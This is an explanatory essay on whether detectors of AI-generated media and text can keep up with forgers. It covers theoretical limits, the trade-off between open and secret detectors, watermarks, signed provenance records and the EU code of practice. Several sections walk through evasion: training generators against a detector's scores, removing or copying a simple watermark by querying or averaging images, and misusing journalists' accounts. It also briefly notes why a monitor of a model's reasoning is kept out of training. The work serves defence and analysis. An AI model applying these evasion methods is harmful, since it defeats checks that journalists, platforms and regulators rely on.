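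They also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from word sequences of different lengths, and the estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. The estimates for longer sequences are probably too high. They had 500 passages from each source, and most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of that size. Two samples of purely human text would also share few six-word sequences, so they would look very different by this measure.

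The reply assumes that an account's posts are independent. If a hundred posts consist of ten groups of ten near-copies, they give the detector only about as much evidence as ten independent posts, and the exclamation-mark detector misjudges 38% of accounts instead of 16%. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples by adding terms that grow with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups, so detection remains possible but takes more text.

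The calculation treats an account's posts as independent draws from human writing as a whole, but one person's posts share that person's habits. Suppose people use exclamation marks in 45% of posts on average, and one user does so in 55%. After 400 posts, the detector has a 98% chance of calling this user a bot. More text makes the error more likely, because the detector gets better at distinguishing the user from the average person. To avoid this, the defender needs a feature that separates machines from every plausible human author, which is a stronger condition than a TV above zero between two averages.

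Schnell makes the same criticism of the underlying model. Human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write very differently, and neither does machine writing. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang's team gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 12%, so machine editing made the essays more likely to pass as human. Another team built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate schools, and reported near-perfect results with no disadvantage for non-native speakers. The two results are compatible because they concern different writers, texts and detectors.

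The theoretical dispute of 2023 has more or less ended in agreement. As Schnell explains, Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when two distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence can make up for it. Schnell cautions that although a longer text never makes the best detector worse, the detector's error need not approach zero. The list of prime numbers from the first section is an example.

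### Unlimited detectors and real ones

The limits so far apply even to a detector with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of both distributions. Such a detector could catch fakes that no real one could. A computer program normally gets its random numbers by expanding a short random *seed* into a long sequence that only looks random. With a 32-bit seed and a fixed prompt, a language model can write at most $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) different texts. A detector that knew the model and the prompt could generate them all and check whether a suspect text is among them. A person would practically never write a long text on that list, so TV is close to 1 and almost perfect detection is possible in principle. With a 256-bit seed it is still possible in principle, but no computer could finish the search.

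So a large total variation distance (TV) doesn't guarantee that a practical detector can find the difference. Three theorems show how far detectors of limited size can fall short of the detection accuracy that TV allows.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider all discriminators with a given architecture and $p$ parameters. Instead of TV, they use the *neural net distance*, which in its simplest form is the largest difference in average score between real and generated items that any of these discriminators achieves. Suppose a generator only returns items from a stock of real items drawn at random. They prove that if the stock contains on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ items (up to a logarithmic factor), the neural net distance is almost certainly at most $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that small changes to a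 discriminator's parameters change its scores only slightly.

A rough calculation shows why. The chance that a given discriminator's average score on a stock of $m$ random items is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. If each of the $p$ parameters is a 32-bit number, there are at most $2^{32p}$ different discriminators. Once $m$ exceeds about $11p/\varepsilon^2$, the chance of an error is so small that probably none of these discriminators is off by more than $\varepsilon$.

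Retraining a discriminator of the same size can't help, because the theorem covers every setting of its parameters. As described earlier, retraining stops a GAN's generator from settling on one output, but it may not stop the generator from settling on a large stock of outputs. If the content varies continuously, a new real item practically never matches one in the stock. The TV between the stock and the real distribution is therefore 1, the maximum, and a detector that stored the stock would make no errors.

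For a detector with a million parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the rough calculation gives a stock of 1.1 billion items. Smaller stocks may well be enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The theorem covers only discriminators that judge one item at a time. A defender who collects about 39,000 outputs from a generator with a stock of 1.1 billion has an even chance of finding an exact duplicate, which would be very suspicious among supposedly new photographs.

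A generator that only returns stored photographs is no use to most forgers, since each output is a copy of something real. But Arora and colleagues also show that a mixture of small generator networks can fool the detector, if each network can produce outputs arbitrarily close to any single item. The number of networks needed grows only slightly faster than $p$, and one network with roughly $p^2$ parameters can combine them.

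### How large must the generator be?

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, had proved a related theorem in 2009. It concerns *circuits*, which are networks of simple logical operations, and it requires the generator to be as varied as the real source in a specific sense. Suppose real content consists of strings of $n$ bits, and no string has a probability above $2^{-(n-k)}$. The number $k$ then measures how far the source falls short of producing all strings equally often. For any size $s$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a generator that

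- also gives no string a probability above $2^{-(n-k)}$,
- differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the real source in the probability of passing any test that a circuit of size $s$ can carry out, and
- is itself a circuit whose size is $s$ times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $2^k$.

If $k$ is small, the generator is only somewhat larger than the tests it fools. But $k$ is large for photographs. A 64 × 64 colour image takes up 98,304 bits. If a program could compress such photographs to half their size on average, $k$ would be at least 49,152, and no computer could hold a circuit of size $2^{49{,}152}$. The theorem is still true of photographs, but it doesn't give a generator anyone could build. Trevisan and colleagues note that the exponential factor disappears if the generator doesn't have to be as varied as the source. A stored set of random samples is then enough, as in the theorem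 of Arora and colleagues.

A generator generally has to be larger than the tests it fools. Trevisan and colleagues show that for any size $s$ there are targets that no circuit of size $s$ can imitate well enough to fool moderately larger tests. A defender with more computing power than the forger therefore has some hope.

Dwork and Tankala avoided this obstacle in a related setting, imitating a source of yes-or-no answers to random questions. They prove that some imitator of size at most $s$ fools every test of size up to $s^{100}$, to within a tolerance of 1/10. But $s$ depends on the source and can't be chosen, and for questions of $n$ bits the only guarantee is that it doesn't exceed $n^{10^{300}}$. The result matters for complexity theory but has no bearing on generators of realistic size.

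They also consider detectors of limited size that receive many items. Collecting more items helps such a detector in much the same way as it helps an unlimited one, but the gain builds on the difference that detectors of about its size can measure, rather than on the true TV. So a defender can't put the true TV into the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues and conclude that a practical detector will succeed with the number of samples the formula gives.

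### Passing every practical test without being real

In the third theorem, the generator is simple and the discriminators may be much more complex. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) relies on the cryptographic assumption that *local pseudorandom generators* exist. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. It is local if each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

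A popular candidate calculates each output bit from a different set of five input bits. It adds the first three to the product of the other two and returns 1 if the sum is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + (1 × 1) = 3, so the output is 1.

If such a function turns 100 random bits into 200, it can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. A detector with unlimited computing power and a list of these strings would hardly ever be wrong, but if the assumption holds, an efficient detector can do practically no better than guess.

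Chen and colleagues carry this idea over to neural networks. Their real distribution must itself be the output of a polynomial-size network with a fixed number of layers, fed with uniform random numbers, and it must be "diverse" in a technical sense that they describe as mild. Under the assumption, there is a generator, also of polynomial size and with a fixed number of layers, that has two properties:

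1. No discriminator network gets more than a negligible difference in average score between its output and the real distribution, as long as the discriminator's size, its number of layers and the steepness of its score grow at most polynomially.
2. The Wasserstein distance between its output and the real distribution stays above a fixed constant.

The discriminators may be far larger than the generator. This is consistent with the limit Trevisan and colleagues found, because their theorem has to cover every sufficiently varied source, while Chen and colleagues assume a source that a simple network can produce.

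The result also holds even with unlimited data and complete training, since it concerns the exact average scores over both distributions. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed discriminators of unlimited capacity when they proved that a GAN's generator ends up reproducing the real data. With discriminators of practical size, a generator can fool the discriminator completely without reproducing the real data.

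The theorem depends on an unproved assumption, although several known families of attacks provably fail against the candidate function. Chen and colleagues explain that an unconditional proof is unlikely to appear soon, because proving that a suitable generator fools even quite restricted discriminators would settle long-open questions about circuits in complexity theory. They also trained a neural discriminator to tell the candidate function's output from random strings, and it failed. This is modest support, because an attack designed for this function might do better than ordinary training.

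For the popular argument, this means that fooling every practical detector would not prove that a generator's output is like real content. The generator might have learned the real distribution, or its output might differ from that distribution in a way that no feasible computation can find. The two cases look the same to somebody who has to decide whether a particular video is genuine.

None of these theorems implies that training a generator leads to this result. Chen and colleagues build their generator by hand around a cryptographic function. Arora and colleagues take random samples. Trevisan and colleagues prove that a suitable circuit exists for each source, but they don't consider how a forger could use a detector's scores to find it. During training, a generator learns from differences that the current detector can measure, and it may stop improving long before it has removed those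 that other detectors of the same size could measure.

The generators that researchers have trained are far from these limits. In every round, new detectors caught most of the images from Pathak and Dufour's StyleGAN2 generators. A new detector with the same architecture would have failed against the kind of generator that Arora and colleagues describe.

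## Who can query the detector, and evidence outside the content

To train a generator against a detector, a forger needs the detector's parameters, its answers, or a similar detector as a substitute. Premise 1 assumes the forger has this access, but the detector's operator decides how much to give. The operator can rarely refuse all access, because journalists, schools and the public also need the detector's answers.

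The more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get round it. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) named this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. They held three workshops with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, and distinguished five levels of detector exposure. The right-hand column of the table applies the experiments from earlier sections to each level.

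| Exposure | What a forger gets | What the forger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published trained model | The parameters | Follow the detector's gradient |
| Open queries | Almost unlimited answers | Train on scores or verdicts, or build a surrogate detector |
| Published design, no parameters | The architecture and training method | Train a copy and follow its gradient |
| Controlled access | A few answers, with a stolen or borrowed account | Test finished fakes |
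| Private use | No answers | Train against other detectors and hope for transfer |

By one estimate, if anyone can query a detector with 99.9% accuracy, a forger can beat it by submitting 1,000 variations of a fake on average. This assumes that each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Slightly altered copies of one fake resemble each other, so a detector may well reject all of them. But a forger who uses each of the detector's answers to choose the next variation may need far fewer than 1,000.

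Leibowicz and colleagues also expect that withholding a detector's parameters may make evasion much harder, even if its design is published. Pathak and Dufour's results suggest that this protection can be weak. Their generators trained against one copy of ResNet-50 and then fooled other copies they had not seen, so a forger with similar training data may hardly need the original parameters.

### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

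The argument for keeping a detector secret is that forgers can't train a generator on outputs they can't get. Leibowicz and colleagues note that fraud prevention often relies on keeping methods obscure for a time, and they recommend using the best detectors sparingly.

The main argument for openness is that outsiders can find a detector's errors. In a 2020 competition that Facebook funded, teams built detectors from videos that Facebook had filmed and altered. The entry that ranked first on Facebook's own videos, with about 83% accuracy, ranked 905th on videos from real users, with about 57%. The best entry on the users' videos reached only about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had made those videos to evade the detectors, so keeping the detectors secret would not have helped. An operator who tests a private detector only on in-house data could easily miss a failure this large.

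Keeping a detector secret also shuts out people with good reasons to use it. Human rights groups, for example, need to answer claims that genuine footage of abuse is fake. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that access restrictions could leave users in poorer countries with little help, but add that without restrictions, detectors may be useless everywhere.

One recommended compromise is "goldilocks exposure". A few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors. Civil society groups would get weaker versions through a monitored service with query limits, and would vet journalists and others who want access. Content that might be harmful would go on to the stronger detectors.

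This arrangement has a weakness if the weaker version is built like the stronger one, because a forger could use the public version as a surrogate detector. Carlini and Farid found that even a weak surrogate can be good enough. Two versions that relied on different features would be safer.

TrueMedia.org, which ran a service for checking political deepfakes and other media, chose the most open option when it closed down. Its *Open source release* (January 27, 2025) announced that its detectors for images, video and audio were available under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Researchers can now test and improve the detectors, and newsrooms can run their own copies. But a forger who has the trained models can follow their gradients, and nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. Unless somebody retrains them, the detectors are also fixed, so premises 1 and 4 both hold.

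### Ways to limit the training signal

If an operator keeps the detector's parameters closed, a forger loses only the exact gradient and can follow a surrogate detector's gradient instead. Returning verdicts instead of scores slows training, mostly while the detector is still strong. With verdicts, preference training needs about 50 times as many queries as it would with scores if 1% of the fakes pass, but only about three times as many if 20% pass. The forger can still use verdicts to search for the detector's decision boundary by bisection.

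Suppose the operator also limits each account to ten checks a day. Scoring the 10,000 texts needed for 5,000 preference pairs would take 1,000 days with one account, but only ten days with 100 accounts. The limit therefore works only if it is difficult to open many accounts. It also does less to stop a forger who wants a single fake without training a generator. If 5% of fakes pass the detector, a forger with one account has a 95% chance of finding one that passes within six days.

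Using several detectors and choosing one at random for each query makes the answers noisier, but it doesn't remove the training signal. If three detectors score a fake 0.9, 0.6 and 0, random choice gives an average of 0.5. With enough queries, a forger can train on that average as on any other fixed score. Random choice can also help a forger who needs only one fake to pass. If a fake passes two of the three detectors and the operator chooses again for each submission, the forger needs 1.5 tries on average.

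A detector that outsiders cannot query offers better protection, especially if its architecture differs from those of the detectors a forger can train against. An operator can use it for occasional audits, although acting visibly on its verdicts gives forgers some information. AI developers have a similar reason to keep a monitor of a model's conduct out of that model's training objective. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers across the industry worry that changes in training could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

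Platforms can also delay acting on a detector's verdicts. Leibowicz and colleagues rank a platform's responses by how much they reveal. Removing or labelling a post immediately reveals the most. Acting later against an account, without identifying the post responsible, reveals little, and using verdicts only for overall statistics reveals nothing. If a platform suspends an account a week after it posted 50 fakes, the forger doesn't know which of them the detector caught.

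Delaying the detector's answers is most effective against training that needs new answers at every step. RealGen's generator trained for about 230 steps, which would take more than four years with a week's wait at each step. But a forger who uses preference pairs can submit all 10,000 texts at once and wait one week.

The fakes stay online during the delay. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a teenage bully who is satisfied if a fake of a schoolmate stays up for a few hours, and a market manipulator who needs to fool trading programs for only a fraction of a second. Delay therefore works better against long-running campaigns than against single fakes that do their damage quickly.

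### Watermarks and secret keys

The detectors discussed so far look for *artifacts*, traces that a generator leaves by accident. The operator of a generator can instead add a trace on purpose, such as an invisible *watermark*, which is a pattern of small changes that a person can't see but a suitable detector can find.

A secret key can help a detector recognise a generator's images. For example, a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers from 0 to 255. The key assigns a plus sign to a random half of them and a minus sign to the rest. The generator raises each plus number by 3 and lowers each minus number by 3. To check an image, the detector adds up the plus numbers, subtracts the minus numbers and divides by 12,288. The result is close to 0 for an unmarked image and close to 3 for a marked one. If the numbers typically lie about 50 levels from middle grey, a threshold of 1.5 misclassifies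 about one in 2,300 images, marked or unmarked.

Better generators don't weaken this detector, because the operator marks every output, however realistic. But the detector only checks for the mark, so a forger can evade it by using a generator that adds no mark, without training against the detector.

A forger who wants to use the marked generator has to remove the watermark, and the same argument applies. If the detector returned the exact result, the forger could raise one number in the image at a time and see whether the result went up or down. After 12,289 queries, including one for the unchanged image, the forger would know every sign. Yes-or-no answers would require only slightly more queries. The forger would first search for the boundary and then test each number there, much as Lowd and Meek did with a linear spam filter.

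The forger could then remove the mark from every image made with that key, or add it to a genuine photograph to make it look generated. For more complicated watermarks, a forger could train a network to edit images, rewarding it when the detector finds no watermark. The edited images would still have to look good (premise 3).

Query limits don't always prevent this. In the simple scheme, a forger could average 3,000 marked images and 3,000 similar unmarked ones, compare the averages at each position, and recover about 99% of the signs without querying the detector. A designer can make this harder by changing the pattern from image to image.

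### Google's terms of access

Access to the detector for Google's watermark, SynthID, has changed a great deal since 2025. Google launched a checking website in May 2025 with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers, according to its *SynthID Detector*. A later sign-up page, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, restricts access to active journalists and verification professionals with a corporate email address, which excludes freelancers who have only a personal one.

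Google's SynthID detection website is an example of the detection dilemma applied to a watermark. Google opened the site to everyone in October 2026, and it can now also find the watermark in media from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Users must log in, and Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports a limit of around ten checks a day. A Google spokesperson reportedly told Ars Technica that the limit is meant to stop people from using the results to learn how to remove SynthID.

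The detector's answers have also become less detailed. The 2025 version highlighted the parts of a file most likely to contain the watermark, while the public version reports only whether it found one. This change gives a forger less to train on, though it is unclear whether Google made it for security.

International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide* mentions reports of about a million requests a day. A forger making 1,000 requests a day from 100 accounts would be responsible for 0.1% of that traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google bars bulk queries and deletes uploads after returning the result, but keeps a signature of the media for 24 hours. If Google uses these signatures to notice people testing many versions of one file, a forger could spread the versions over several days.

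A forger may be able to copy a watermark onto a real photograph, so Engadget is too optimistic in suggesting that checking for a watermark should eliminate false positives. A negative result is even less conclusive. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes a warning on Google's website: "This is not a general AI detector".

### Signed provenance records

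A *provenance record* is information about where a file came from, attached to the file. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) describes one industry standard, C2PA Content Credentials, which records how media was created and edited. Because anyone can write a false record, the camera, editing program or AI service that creates a record also adds a digital signature.

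The signing software computes a *hash* of the file, a short string that in practice no other file shares, and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can create one. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, which invalidates the signature.

For this kind of check, premise 1 can hold completely while premise 2 fails. A forger can download the checking program, read its code and run it a billion times, and it will reject every attempt without indicating which was closest. In a typical scheme, a guess succeeds about once in $2^{128}$ attempts. A forger who had made a billion billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have about a 0.1% chance of having succeeded. Making the image more realistic doesn't help, because the signature depends on a secret that the image doesn't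 contain.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the key signed that exact file. A forger could steal a key, or display a fake on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature would then be valid, because the camera did take the photograph. A forger can also remove a record that labels a file as AI-generated, and International Business Times notes that records often disappear when people save, edit or upload files. Most genuine photographs have no signature either, so a missing one is weak evidence of forgery.

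Signatures therefore work best when viewers expect them. If a news agency signs all its photographs, a forger can't produce a fake that passes the agency's check, but can still circulate an unsigned one among people who don't check.

### What the EU code asks of providers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to make their output detectable. The European Commission announced the final version of a voluntary code on June 10, 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The legal duties have applied since August 2, although systems on the market before then have until December 2 (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Commission says that it and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and that about 190 organisations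 had signed it by the end of July.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally calls for providers to put both a signed record and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts are exempt.

Providers who sign the code must also offer a free tool that finds these marks. The tool must be available to the general public if they may see the content. Providers can publish a specification, release software or run an online service.

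For signed records, all three options are safe as long as the private key stays secret. The choice matters more for watermarks, because anyone who can run the detector on their own computer can query it without limit. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues encourages rate limits and requires good security practices where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. But it also guarantees unlimited free queries to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups, which makes their accounts more valuable to a forger than an ordinary user's. Leibowicz and colleagues had imagined a case like this, in which an intelligence service steals a reporter's password and uses it to test fakes until the operator notices the extra traffic and locks the account.

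The code makes artifact detectors, which it calls "forensic detection", optional because they were not mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Providers may restrict the detectors' results to verified experts, and may do the same for text watermarks, which can give misleading results. The stated reason is unreliability, but restricting access also helps reduce the risk that forgers will train against the detectors.

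### Accounts and outside facts

A platform can also judge the account that posts a fake, but a forger can learn to evade this check too where it relies on behaviour the forger controls. Software that runs fake accounts can learn which posting times, phrases and contacts get accounts suspended, much as the agents in the simulated influence campaigns learned to evade detectors.

Evading detection can defeat the purpose of a campaign. Suppose 1,000 accounts post the same false claim within an hour. The claim reaches many people quickly, but the coordination is easy to notice. If the forger spreads the posts over a month, the accounts look more like independent people, but the claim may never become prominent. Pooling many posts from one account also gives the platform more evidence, as long as the posts still differ from a real person's.

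Some facts about an account, such as its age, don't depend on its output. A forger can't train a generator to produce a two-year-old account. The forger has to wait two years, buy one or steal one.

Facts about the world can expose a fake in a similar way. Leibowicz and colleagues mention a political candidate who was abroad on the day of a supposed recording, and footage of the same event from another angle. A detector's score doesn't show where the candidate was. The forger can choose a different date, but then the fake has to agree with the witnesses, travel records and other footage from that day.
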